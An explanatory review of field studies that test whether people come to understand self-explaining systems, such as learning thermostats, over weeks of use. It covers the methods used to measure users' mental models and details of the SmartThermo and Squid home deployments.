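# Long-running user studies of intelligible systems and what their users learn

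## What these studies are and what they try to find out

Many everyday devices and programs make decisions for their users. A thermostat picks the temperature, a music service picks the next song, and a phone works out whether its owner is free to talk. Some designers build such systems to explain themselves, in the hope that people who can see the reasons will use the system better and trust it about as much as it deserves. A small group of studies, most of them from human-computer interaction, tests this over time. Researchers let people live or work with a self-explaining system for days or weeks, then ask them how it works to find out whether they have learned how it makes decisions.

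Answering that question requires some agreement on what the system must show and what a person must understand to count as knowing.

### Intelligible systems

In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, gave the definition that later researchers took up. Their subject was context-aware systems, meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense. An intelligible system, in their sense, is one designed to show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. ("Knows" is a loose word here. It covers whatever the sensors have recorded and whatever the software has inferred from the recordings.)

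Bellotti and Edwards wanted systems to be intelligible so that people could control them. A person can only overrule a system sensibly if she has some idea of what it is about to do and why. One of their examples was a thermostat. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature, but it cannot determine whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it and whether she has just come back from a jog. The person in the room has to step in, and she can because the thermostat displays its set temperature. If the setting is reasonable and the room is sweltering, she can work out that something has broken. If the thermostat were hidden somewhere in the building or had no display, the machinery would run just as well, but she would lose her means of correcting it.

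A learning thermostat needs more explanation than that one, which needed very little. Scientific American's *Living with the Nest thermostat #1* describes a device that tracks every adjustment its owner makes, gets weather information from the internet and slowly learns the owner's habits. The temperature on the display no longer explains why the heating came on at six. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, studied people who lived with a Nest and found that they liked it overall but had trouble understanding how it worked.

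Other researchers use "explainable" or "interpretable" for much the same property. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach kept the older word, "intelligible", because it emphasizes giving particular people an understanding of the system. They also warn that explanations do not guarantee understanding. In an experiment they ran with collaborators, lay participants predicted apartment prices with a model's help, and those who could see the model's internal weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because they had too much to take in. This is why the definition includes the word "designed". "Intelligible" describes what a system's makers built it to show, and whether anyone learned anything from it remains an open question.

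### What an explanation can answer

Lim and Dey (2011), in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, sorted explanations by the question each one answers. Their prototype, Laksa, showed a person's friends and colleagues whether she was available, based on her location, movement, surrounding sounds, phone ringer setting, calendar and who was asking. Users picked a question from a menu. The table lists the main questions, with made-up answers for a learning thermostat.

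| Question | What the answer gives | A thermostat's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | The current state | "The target is 20 degrees." |
| Why | The reasons for this output | "You turned the heating up at this hour on each of the last five weekdays." |
| Why not | The reasons against some other output | "The target is not 16 because you have never turned it down before ten." |
| How to | The conditions that generally lead to an output | "A setting joins the schedule once you have chosen it several days running." |
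| What if | The output under different conditions | "If you turned it down tonight and tomorrow, later evenings would be cooler." |
| Inputs | The information that affects the output | "Your adjustments, the time and the weather." |
| Certainty | How confident the system is | "High for weekdays, low for weekends." |

Lim and Dey simplified what Laksa showed its users. They left out some of the sound measurements, renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness", and offered what-if questions only about overall availability, since users can't usefully alter the entropy of the noise around them. These choices were sensible, but they limited learning, because even a user who studied every screen would have seen only a partial, simplified account of Laksa.

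Explanations also differ in scope: a local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation describes the whole model. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) matched explanation methods to the questions they can answer. A system can explain how the model works by listing the factors that carry most weight across the whole model, and why it produced a particular output by listing the factors that carry most weight in that case. It can answer "what if" questions by showing how the output shifts as one input changes. The same display can answer two questions that the paper added: what is the smallest change that would produce a different result, and how much could change without altering this one?

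Whether an explanation covers a single decision or the whole system matters a good deal for what users learn over weeks. In daily use, people see decisions one at a time, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point out that most techniques for explaining a complex model after the fact are also local, meaning that they explain individual decisions. An owner who reads "because you turned it up yesterday" on thirty mornings has been given a reason for each decision but still has to infer the rule behind them.

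"Why" may not be the question people most want to ask. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos or read reports of robots doing housework, then rated how important their own questions were. Why-questions, the main focus of explainability research, had the second-lowest average rating. The highest ratings went to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it made sure that it was acting correctly. The participants were not living with a robot, and the videos lasted 35 seconds on average, so priorities might be different after a few weeks of use. Still, people who ignore a system that offers only why-explanations may have wanted a different kind of explanation.

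### What a person can know

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict what it does. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues distinguish functional models, which cover how to use a system but not how it works inside, from structural models, which cover how and why it produces its outputs.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with a learning thermostat. Ana knows that turning the dial warms the flat, and that after the first week or so she hardly needs to touch it. This is a functional model, and on most days it is all she needs. Ben has a structural model because he knows that the thermostat records each adjustment and builds its schedule from the ones that recur. A guest with a fever turns the heating up to 25°C three nights in a row, and the following week the flat is stifling at midnight. Both Ana and Ben can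 turn the dial down, but Ben can also explain what happened, and he expects to have to turn it down for several nights before the schedule changes. Kulesza and colleagues similarly point out that knowing how to use a computer doesn't help someone fix one that won't turn on.

Carl also has a theory. He has noticed that the thermostat is connected to the internet, and he believes it copies the neighbors' settings. His mental model is structural because it is about how the device makes decisions, but it is wrong. Soundness is how closely a person's mental model matches the way the system works. Carl's model is detailed but has very little soundness, and it will lead him to complain to the neighbors about settings they don't control.

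*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a later laboratory study, applies "soundness" to explanations, not mental models. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers all of the system. A reader can still form an unsound mental model from a sound explanation if she misreads it or fills its gaps with guesses.

According to *From Use to Oversight* (2026), which applies the distinction between functional and structural models to AI writing assistants, people form mental models by combining what they have been told, including explanations, with what they infer from use. The resulting models are often simplified but good enough for everyday reasoning. Kulesza and colleagues noted in 2012 that a mental model can be hard to change once it has formed, even when the person knows of evidence against it. If Carl settles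 on the neighbors in week one, another month of correct explanations may not change his mind.

### Why researchers leave the laboratory

In the 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, 17 people listened to up to eight songs that a program had recommended. A researcher gave them explanations on paper and, after each song, asked why they thought the program had chosen it. This is a good way to find out which explanations can teach people something, but it cannot show whether anyone would read them in everyday life. Lim and Dey's participants did use Laksa in cafés and libraries, but an experimenter followed them around the campus, described an incident and asked them to explore the system to find out what had happened.

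At home or at work, people may ignore explanations that bring no clear benefit, as the 2013 study notes. It cites earlier work by Bunt and colleagues, who found very little interest in explanations of any type among users with no direct control over a system's reasoning. Some people who do want an explanation have trouble asking for one. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a pilot study in which lay users struggled to ask a planning system questions and used its explanation interface less than the designers had intended.

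A field deployment is a study in which people use the system in their own home or workplace, on their own schedule. It puts the choice of whether to look back in their hands. It also gives them time to change. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, a drift that a single session would have missed. (Whether they understood the chatbot any better is another matter.)

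Lim and Dey had decent reasons for choosing a laboratory study over a field deployment. Usability faults in their early prototype could have obscured the results, and it is harder in the field to see what people are doing and why. But a laboratory session probably overstates how much attention people pay to explanations in ordinary life, and it may understate what they learn gradually.

### The usual course of a deployment

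Most deployments follow roughly the same course. The researchers install the system, or give people access to it, and then train them. The training may be a quick demonstration of the controls or a proper lesson on how the system reaches its decisions, and the choice can matter a lot. Participants then use the system freely while software logs record what they do. In some projects they also keep a diary, noting their experiences with the system soon after they happen. The study ends with an exit interview, in which participants describe how they think the system works, often with a questionnaire or a test as well.

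The 2012 study by Kulesza and colleagues lasted five days and used an internet radio program. Participants took a tutorial on the first day, used the program at home while the researchers logged their activity, then returned to answer the same comprehension questions a second time. The researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations, but they were otherwise free to use the program as they liked. Yang and Newman studied a commercial product and relied on what people told them, interviewing 23 people, ten of whom also took part in a three-week diary study.

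Long-running studies take a lot of work. According to *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025), researchers have to fix bugs while the study is running, find and keep participants, settle on measures, and manage without constant observation.

### How rare such studies are

Few papers on explainable AI test anything with people, let alone for weeks. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 used phrases that suggested testing with people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested with people.

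That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and missed any user study not described there in one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues remark that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%, but counts based on the papers themselves are higher than that. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Nauta and colleagues that found user studies in 22% of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%. The share in the machine-learning literature seems to be between a tenth and a fifth. It is higher at human-computer interaction venues, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out of their count.

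An abstract can also suggest that a paper includes a user study when it doesn't. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened titles and abstracts for signs that people had evaluated the system. They then read the 274 healthcare papers that remained and found that 84 contained no user study.

User studies do not always measure understanding. Many of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues read only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In 2022 a review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, found that most earlier studies had measured at a single point in time, and it called for work that follows people for longer. Very few studies, therefore, have people use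 an intelligible system in their daily lives and then check what they have learned, and several of the most important are more than ten years old.

People have drawn three different conclusions from this thin evidence. Some think that people learn how a system works by using it over time, as long as it shows the reasons for what it does as it runs. Others think that use alone leaves people with a working routine but a shaky theory of the system, so somebody has to teach them its structure. A third group thinks that most people, like Ana, get what they want from a functional model and don't need a structural one.

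## How researchers measure what a user has understood

To choose between these views, researchers need to find out what a person knows about a system. They can't inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, draw, choose, predict or do. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) sorts the usual methods into four groups: interviews and other questions from a researcher, participant-led talk, structured judgments such as tests, and artifacts such as drawings. According to the proposal, each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare.

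A good measure should distinguish among users who have no theory of how their thermostat works, users whose theory is right, and users whose theory is wrong, but several common measures can't.

### Interviews

In an open interview, the researcher asks how the system works, listens and follows up. This assumes that people can put their mental model into words, and that they had one before anybody asked. The method's great advantage is that people can say things the researcher never thought of. Carl's theory would come out within minutes, whereas few people writing a multiple-choice test about thermostats would think to include the neighbors. But as Block and Ragan point out in *Micro-entries* (2020), people vary in how well they express themselves, and their memories are imperfect. Someone looking back over weeks of use can easily overgeneralize or forget important details.

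People with no technical background may also feel that they have nothing to say. In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues found a way around this. They had put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed, on a scale from red to green, a machine-learning system's estimate of how interruptible the manager was. The researchers wanted to know what the managers' staff made of it, and worried that these people, who knew no programming, would not venture an opinion. So they split the question into four parts:

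1. What information can the system sense?
2. How important is each of these inputs?
3. How does the system combine them into an estimate?
4. Which of your own experiences support this account?

Carl could easily answer all four questions. He would say that the thermostat senses the neighbors' settings, that the flat upstairs counts most, that it takes some sort of average, and that he knows this because the heating came on the evening the people upstairs got back from vacation. His last answer is probably the most useful, since it shows the researcher where the belief came from.

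Tullio and colleagues interviewed each person five times, for 30 to 60 minutes each time. The first interview took place before the screens went up and ended with questions about how such a system might work. The other four followed about a week apart.

The researchers then coded the transcripts, marking each input a participant named, each condition ("if there are voices in the room, it goes red"), each connection in which one part of the system fed another, each list of priorities, and each pattern the participant thought the system had learned from past behavior. Finally, they grouped whole models by similarity, which gave four types.

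Comparing the inputs with the real system was fairly straightforward because the team could look up what each manager's statistical model used. All four models used talking, and three used keyboard and mouse activity. Answers about the calendar were harder to judge. One manager's model responded to calendar windows open on the screen, but none of the models read the appointments, so a participant who says "it looks at her calendar" is almost right about that manager and wrong about the other three.

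Scoring these lists by percentage can also overstate what a user has learned. Suppose someone names two correct inputs and four wrong ones in the first week, then two correct and one wrong in the last. Her share of correct answers has doubled, from a third to two thirds, but she has only ruled out some bad guesses and hasn't identified anything new. This is roughly what happened in the study. Judging how well users understand the way the inputs fit together is harder still, because there is no formula for how close a list of yes-or-no rules comes to a statistical model, so the researchers had to use their judgment.

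They made the comparison easier in two ways. They stopped the models from learning once the screens were installed, because otherwise the right answer would have changed from week to week and from manager to manager. They also selected the features that were both important and interpretable, and gave them plain labels such as "talking detected". For two managers, using only these features did not reduce accuracy. For another, the full model was right 98.2% of the time, while a model using only the selected features was right 86.5% of the time, so even a participant who had learned every feature on display would have known only part of what drove the estimates. The comparison is harder with a commercial learning thermostat, because it keeps learning during the study and its makers may not reveal how it works.

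### Teach-back and drawing

In a teach-back, the participant explains the system to an imaginary listener, and the researcher judges how accurate the explanation is. The method assumes that anyone who understands a thing can teach it, which seems doubtful. A participant may know exactly how the system works and still explain it badly, while another may be fluent just from having described it before. Teaching also encourages people to leave out what they don't understand, because a lesson full of admitted uncertainty feels like a poor one.

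Drawing suits people who think in diagrams. They usually draw a concept map, with boxes for the parts and lines for the links between them, so they have to state which parts are connected. Researchers who use this method assume that a person's mental model consists of parts and links. Block and Ragan note that mapping takes instruction and practice, and that researchers usually evaluate only the finished map, so they don't see how the ideas changed as it was drawn. A line can also be ambiguous. Ben's arrow from "my adjustments" to "schedule" is correct, but it doesn't show that he expects the change to take several nights.

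A quicker alternative is to show people several diagrams or explanations and ask which comes closest to what they believe. The answers are easy to score, but recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one, and Carl's belief will show up in the results only if one of the options includes the neighbors.

### Comprehension tests

In a comprehension test, researchers ask every participant the same questions and mark the answers against a key. Kulesza and colleagues used six multiple-choice questions in their 2012 study of an internet radio program. For each question, participants read a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists similar to the Beatles, and chose which of four actions would best achieve it.

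To separate knowledge from lucky guesses, the researchers also asked how many of the four options the person could rule out before choosing, and converted this number into a confidence value from 1 to 4. They scored each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, multiplied each score by its confidence value, and added up the six results. The total ranges from −24 (all wrong with full confidence) to +24 (all right with full confidence).

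Take someone who answers four questions correctly at confidence 3 and two wrongly at confidence 4. She earns 4 × 3 = 12 and loses 2 × 4 = 8, so her score is 4. Other people can reach a similar total in very different ways:

| Answers | Score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four right at confidence 3, two wrong at 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 2 |
| Five right at confidence 1, one wrong at 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
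| Three right at confidence 4, three wrong at 3, 3 and 2 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 0 |
| Six right at confidence 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Four right at confidence 4, two wrong at 4 | 16 − 8 = 8 | 2 |

The first three people have the same score, though one holds two firm misconceptions, one is nearly always right but hesitant, and one is wrong half the time. The last two rows are more troubling, because a hesitant person who gets everything right scores below a confident one who is certain of two falsehoods. This ranking can be defended, since someone who can't rule out any wrong answers may have been guessing, but it means the score measures a mixture of knowledge and confidence.

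A person who knows nothing and guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at confidence 1 she can expect a score of about −3 over six questions. To expect a score of zero, she would have to correctly rule out two options on every question and guess between the other two.

Kulesza and colleagues knew that confidence might distort their findings, so they repeated the comparison between their two groups without weighting answers by confidence and got nearly identical results. This suggests that the weighting didn't distort the group averages, but it doesn't show what a particular participant understood. The six separate answers are much more informative about that than the total.

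The researchers used the score as a measure of soundness, but every question was about which action to take, so a user with only a functional model could also do well. For example, a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steered the program better than a broad one such as "oldies". A user might learn this from the program's inner workings or just by trying both words, and either way she could answer a question about it correctly.

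### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers also show people a situation and ask what the system will do next. This assumes that a person with a good mental model can use it to simulate the system in her head. In their 2020 paper, Block and Ragan inferred from consistently correct predictions that a person's model was more complete. In a later version of the paper, they say only that such predictions are evidence of a model developed enough for practical use.

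The later wording is better. Ana has no theory, but after a month she can predict that the flat will be at 20 degrees at half past six on a weekday. Carl can predict this too, because the neighbors also get up at six. To distinguish Ben from Carl, a researcher has to find a case where their theories lead to different predictions, such as the week after the feverish guest, when Ben expects the flat to be hot at midnight and Carl expects whatever temperature the people upstairs prefer. Asking for a reason with each prediction also helps.

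Users' predictions are also difficult to score. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people watch a program play an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares. The participants predicted the program's next move four times, and 10, 3, 3 and 80 of them got it exactly right. Blind guessing would have produced two or three correct answers each time, so the group did no better than chance on two of the four predictions by this measure. With results bunched at the bottom and the top, the researchers could find no significant differences between people who had seen different explanations.

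When people predict a program's next move, right-or-wrong scoring gives the same zero to someone who predicted the program's second choice and someone who predicted its thirteenth. Koujalgi and colleagues proposed giving partial credit based on how the program valued each move. For every square, their program estimated its chance of winning minus its chance of losing if it moved there. "Loss in Value" is the value of the move the program chose minus the value of the move the person predicted.

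Suppose the program assigns values of 40 to square A, 37 to square B and −20 to square C, and moves to A. A user who predicted A has a loss of 0, one who predicted B has a loss of 3, and one who predicted C has a loss of 60. The user who predicted B has evidently understood most of the program's objective. Where the values have no clear meaning, researchers can count places in the ranking instead, so that B is one place off and C is two, but this ignores the large difference in value between B and C.

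Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value* (2025), tried the measure on 69 people, who each used one of two versions of a game-playing program's explanations and made 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the versions on one prediction, and Loss in Value showed one on six. The six differences arose because one version listed the program's top five options at its previous move, and people chose their predictions from that list. This worked well in three of the cases, where the game was continuing much as before, but misled people in the other three, where the game had just turned. A researcher who had tested only the quiet moments would have concluded that the list improved people's understanding of the program, when they were only copying from it.

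Partial credit doesn't cure everything. When Koujalgi and colleagues turned ranks into school grades, two of the predictions that almost everybody had failed became ones on which almost everybody got a good grade, which made it no easier to see differences between groups. Loss in Value also requires access to the system's valuation of every option. Researchers who built the system have that, but researchers studying a commercial product usually don't. (For a thermostat they could simply count how many degrees off the prediction was.)

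### Testing before and after

A high score at the end of a study is evidence of learning only if the person could not have got it at the start. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues designed the online experiment in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024) to account for this. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first classified ten people using only common sense. They then worked through ten more cases with explanations and, after each, made a prediction about a slightly altered case. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people.

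The first round of predictions matters because most people already have ideas about who earns a lot, and many of those ideas will match the predictions of a model trained on real incomes. Half the participants received every explanation at once in a written report, and half chose questions to put to a chatbot. Both groups predicted the model's outputs equally well at first, but the chatbot group did significantly better by the end, so Mindlin and colleagues could attribute the difference to how participants received their explanations.

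The researchers also included a made-up attribute, "Work Life Balance", as an attention check. It had no bearing on the model's predictions, and they excluded people who gave it as a reason for their final answers. Some of those people had doubtless stopped paying attention, but others may have believed that the model used it, which is the kind of unsound mental model that a test of understanding should detect. Various exclusions reduced the sample from 200 to 107.

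The whole procedure can take just a few minutes. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched a software agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation, then predicted the same action again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with the paper's own explanations than in three comparison conditions, one of which had no explanation. This is good evidence that the explanations helped participants predict that action, but not that they would remember the agent's logic a week later. An explanation can also improve a prediction simply by giving the answer away.

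In a deployment, it is harder to decide when to take the "before" measurement. Before the installation, people have no system to form a theory about, so Tullio and colleagues could only ask how one might work. Kulesza and colleagues took the measurement straight after the opening tutorial and didn't tell people which answers were right. Subtracting that score from the later one gives the change over the five days of use, excluding whatever people learned from the tutorial. But the maximum score is 24, so a person who scores 20 after the tutorial can gain at most 4 points.

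Many studies don't establish what people knew at the start. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies with 116 separate groups of participants, and for most of these groups the researchers had not reported how much the participants knew about AI.

### Diaries and micro-entries

Diary studies rely less on memory than interviews do, but they depend on people noticing and recording the events that matter. Owners have little reason to write about a thermostat that behaves as expected, so diaries are likely to overrepresent surprises and faults.

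Participants also become less committed as a study goes on. Tullio and colleagues put a short survey on the office screens for visitors to fill in just before knocking on a manager's door. Visitors reported how badly they needed to talk, whether they would interrupt and how much the display had influenced them. The researchers collected 43 responses, 29 of them in the first two weeks. People in a hurry skipped the survey, so the most urgent visits are probably underrepresented. Nineteen responses were anonymous, and two people from outside the study had also been filling in the survey.

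Micro-entries are Block and Ragan's more structured version of a diary. While using the system, a person repeatedly answers two questions: what pattern do you notice, and how would you explain it? The software timestamps each entry, keeps old versions when she edits it, and occasionally prompts her to reconsider an earlier one. The researcher gets a dated history of her beliefs and can look up what she was doing when one changed.

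Block and Ragan illustrate this with an invented user, Shelly, who is examining how an image classifier recognizes a tench. She finds parts of the network that respond to fingers and human faces. Fourteen minutes in, she wonders whether tench are people or fish. A minute later she decides they are fish but can't explain the fingers. At twenty minutes she realizes that the training photographs probably show anglers holding the fish they caught. An interview at the end would most likely have recorded only this conclusion.

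Micro-entries borrow from the microgenetic method, in which psychologists test children very often while they are learning, to catch the moment of change. The method assumes that testing doesn't affect behavior. Micro-entries can hardly meet this condition, because Block and Ragan hope the prompts will make people reflect and so understand the system better. A participant who improves may have learned from the system, from the prompts, or from having somewhere to keep notes. In 2020 Block and Ragan acknowledged that nobody had yet compared the technique with other methods.

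### How asking changes the answer

The same difficulty affects interviews, if less obviously. Block and Ragan cite the psychologist Donald Norman's warning that people who are asked for a reason feel they have to supply one, even if they had none beforehand. Ana has never wondered how the thermostat picks its temperatures, but if a researcher asks her, she'll probably come up with something ("I suppose it goes by the weather?"). The researcher then records a mental model that she may have formed only during the interview.

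Asking users questions can also show them how little they know. They may think they understand a system until they try to write down how it works, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A user who discovers a gap in her understanding may then investigate, which she wouldn't have done otherwise. A user who expects more questions also has a reason to study the display beforehand.

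Repeated interviews may also keep a participant's theory of the system from changing. Tullio and colleagues found that people described much the same overall structure each time, but this could be partly because participants were repeating what they had said the week before. Participants also rarely discussed the system with one another, and some worried that doing so would be "cheating", though the researchers had not discouraged it. In an ordinary office, colleagues would surely talk about a screen that showed when their boss was free. By making the screen something like an exam subject, the study may have removed one of the normal ways people learn about new technology.

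These effects oppose each other, so it's hard to say whether repeated interviews make people look better or worse informed than they would otherwise have been. Researchers could find out by interviewing half the participants every week and the other half only at the end.

### Usage logs and choices

Researchers can collect logs without asking users anything, but inferring understanding from a log assumes that actions reveal beliefs, which they do only loosely. Kulesza and colleagues logged how long people spent with the radio program and counted their "debugging interactions", meaning anything they did to adjust or assess its choices. These included giving feedback, looking up a song's features and asking for the next recommendation. Someone who skips a song as part of a plan to retrain the station produces the same log entry as someone who just dislikes the song. Time is ambiguous too, since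 a short session may mean that the person was efficient or bored.

Researchers can learn more from behavior by giving people a choice that depends on knowing the system's limits. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Han, Balepur and colleagues asked people to answer questions about material in a foreign language. Participants could accept a machine translation or request a professional one. Someone who knows where the machine tends to go wrong should request a professional translation for those passages and accept the machine's elsewhere. Han and colleagues could also observe how these choices changed as people gained experience. A cautious person may request a professional translation every time, whether or not they know the machine's weaknesses, so the pattern of requests is more informative than their number.

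### Rating scales

The simplest method is to ask people how well they understand the system, typically on a scale from 1 to 7. This measures how well they feel they understand it, not how much understanding they can demonstrate, and people who are confident but wrong may rate themselves highly. Mindlin and colleagues collected self-ratings alongside their prediction test, and the ratings did not differ between the two groups even though the test scores did.

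Ratings are nonetheless very common. Mindlin and colleagues report that research on conversational explanation systems has mostly collected people's opinions and seldom tested what they understood.

Readers can't always tell from a paper's wording what it measured. When Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues coded their healthcare studies, they ignored the names that researchers had given to their measures and, where the questionnaires were available, classified each question by its content. This matters because "I understand how the system works" and "Which of these inputs did the system use?" might both appear in a results table as "understanding", though only answers to the second can be marked right or wrong.

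### When measures disagree

Tests with right and wrong answers can also give conflicting results. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) describes the same experiment that Hamid and colleagues analyzed. The researchers measured understanding by scoring both people's written accounts of how the game-playing program worked and their predictions. People who had used the redesigned explanations wrote better accounts, but to the researchers' surprise, their predictions were no better than the other group's and may have been worse. The two groups were almost identical on 11 of the 17 predictions.

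Both results could be right, because describing a program's general aims is a different skill from predicting its next move. The crib list may also have led some people who understood the program well to make worse predictions. But a study using only one of these measures would have reached a different conclusion about the redesign from a study using only the other.

Researchers generally don't choose their measures to fit a theory of what understanding is. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that had tried to bring out people's mental models of AI systems. It found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theoretical commitment, especially in work on explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles.

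The review also found that some studies aimed to test what people knew about one particular system, while others explored lay theories about a whole class of systems. Some methods did not fit the distinction between functional and structural models, because they treated people's models as analogies or as pictures of the machine as a kind of person. If asked to explain the thermostat, Ana may well say that it's "like a butler who's still learning the house". A researcher scoring her answer against a list of correct inputs would have to give it zero, although it includes the important fact that the device learns.

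## The case that people learn a system's logic by living with it

Learning thermostats provide the best evidence that people can pick up a system's logic by living with it. A thermostat acts many times a day, and its owner feels the results. If the house is cold at an odd hour, she has a reason to wonder why, and if the thermostat displays the reason, she can find it in seconds. People who hold this view expect enough of these moments to give her a structural model without being taught. Researchers have tried two learning thermostats, SmartThermo and Squid, in British homes. Both displayed what they had learned from their users, and both studies ended with exit interviews.

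### SmartThermo

For *It is too Hot* (2016), Alan, Shann and colleagues installed thermostats in 30 UK homes for four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of energy changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p, following past prices from the UK electricity market. Each household had a budget of £100. The researchers deducted its heating costs each day, and the household kept what was left. A thermostat that turned itself down when the price rose could therefore save people real money but leave them less comfortable.

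Ten households got a manual thermostat, on which they chose a temperature for each of four price bands. The other twenty got one that learned. Whenever someone chose a temperature, the software used that choice and the current price to update its estimate of how warm the person liked to be at each price. Ten of the learning thermostats had a "direct" design, in which every press of the plus or minus button updated the model and the thermostat immediately switched to the new estimate. It could take several presses to move the target by half a degree. The other ten had an "indirect" design, which held the chosen temperature for an hour, with a countdown on the screen, and then switched to the learned temperature for the current price.

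Both learning designs gave users plenty of clues. The button for confirming a new temperature included the word "learn". A settings page showed the learned temperature for each price band, along with a table of the user's past choices and the price at the time of each.

The researchers interviewed 26 of the 30 households. Three users of the learning designs said that they had never thought about what the thermostat was learning. Most of the others correctly said that it was matching their preferred temperatures to prices. One of them, an antiques dealer, summed this up well, saying it learned "your tolerance for an increase in price". The participants were fairly ordinary people who had answered one of about 3,000 letters sent around a city. Those with a learning thermostat were aged 22 to 76, and Alan and colleagues mention no lesson on how the learning worked.

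A minority instead thought the thermostat learned what temperature they liked at each time of day, and their theory left out price. Ben believes much the same about his own thermostat, and he is right. None of the minority had heard of the Nest or any other smart thermostat, so they probably hadn't borrowed the theory from a product they knew.

The mistake was reasonable. The same app had a page for scheduling the heating by the hour, and people's preferences did depend on the time of day. Prices also followed a rough daily pattern. One participant noticed that energy was cheaper before seven in the morning, so she moved her heating earlier. If the price is usually high at six in the evening, a thermostat that follows the price and one that follows the clock will behave much the same on most evenings, and the difference will show only when the price is unusual.

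The time-of-day theory was more common among people with the indirect design. Two of them were doctoral students in computer science, and they described the learning less accurately than the antiques dealer, who had the direct design. Alan and colleagues suggest that people form better mental models when they are exposed directly to what the algorithm has learned. That seems plausible, because for an hour after each adjustment the indirect thermostat behaved like any other thermostat, and its owner saw the temperature she had chosen instead of the one the model had learned. Most users of the indirect design also said that after the countdown the temperature went back to whatever they had saved before, but it went to the learned temperature for the current price. However, each design had at most ten users, and Alan and colleagues don't report how many of them held which theory.

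Users could know what the thermostat learned from without knowing how it learned. The antiques dealer noticed that it took about four presses to move the target by half a degree, and concluded that each press changed the target by about a tenth of a degree. In fact, the software was treating each press as uncertain evidence of what she wanted. According to the researchers, nobody seemed interested in how the thermostat calculated its temperatures.

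### Squid's straight line

Squid used SmartThermo's indirect design and showed its users much more. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, by McAreavey and colleagues (2024), reports on 18 people in 10 households who lived with Squid for seven weeks in early 2023. It controlled a valve on one radiator in each home, and people operated it through a web app on a tablet. They used it normally for the first three weeks. In the last four, the researchers occasionally simulated tampering with the system and asked people to look out for it.

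Squid used a glass-box model, meaning one simple enough that a person can read its workings directly. It was a straight line from energy price to target temperature, with two parameters. The first was the temperature the user would want if energy were free, and the second was her price sensitivity, or how far the target falls for each extra penny. Everybody started with a default of 22°C and 0.245 degrees per penny. At a price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, the target was therefore

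22 − 0.245 × 20 = 22 − 4.9 = 17.1°C,

which Squid rounded to 17 because the valve only accepted half degrees.

Each household had five of these lines, labeled nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends, and could choose when each one applied. An adjustment on a Saturday afternoon would change only the weekend line. McAreavey and colleagues wanted to know whether people with no background in AI could understand a model that experts would consider especially simple. If they couldn't, they were unlikely to understand a complicated model any better, even with explanations added afterwards.

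The line is easy to read, but the way it changes is harder to follow. Suppose that on the first day, with the price at 20p, a user finds 17 degrees too cold and asks for 20. Squid sets the target to 20 for an hour. It also moves the line part of the way toward her request, but not all the way, because she may have had a passing reason for it. How far the line moves depends on the model's uncertainty about the line relative to the uncertainty it assigns to any single request. With the study's settings, the variance is 3.8 for the line at this price and about 3.03 for a request, so the line moves 3.8 ÷ (3.8 + 3.03), or 56%, of the way from 17.1 to 20. After the hour, the target drops to 18.7, which Squid rounds to 18.5.

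Both parameters change, so her request also affects the temperature at prices she has said nothing about:

| Energy price | Default target | Target after one request for 20°C at 20p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4p (lowest in the study) | 21.7°C | 21.9°C |
| 12.5p (average) | 18.9°C | 20.0°C |
| 20p | 17.1°C | 18.7°C |
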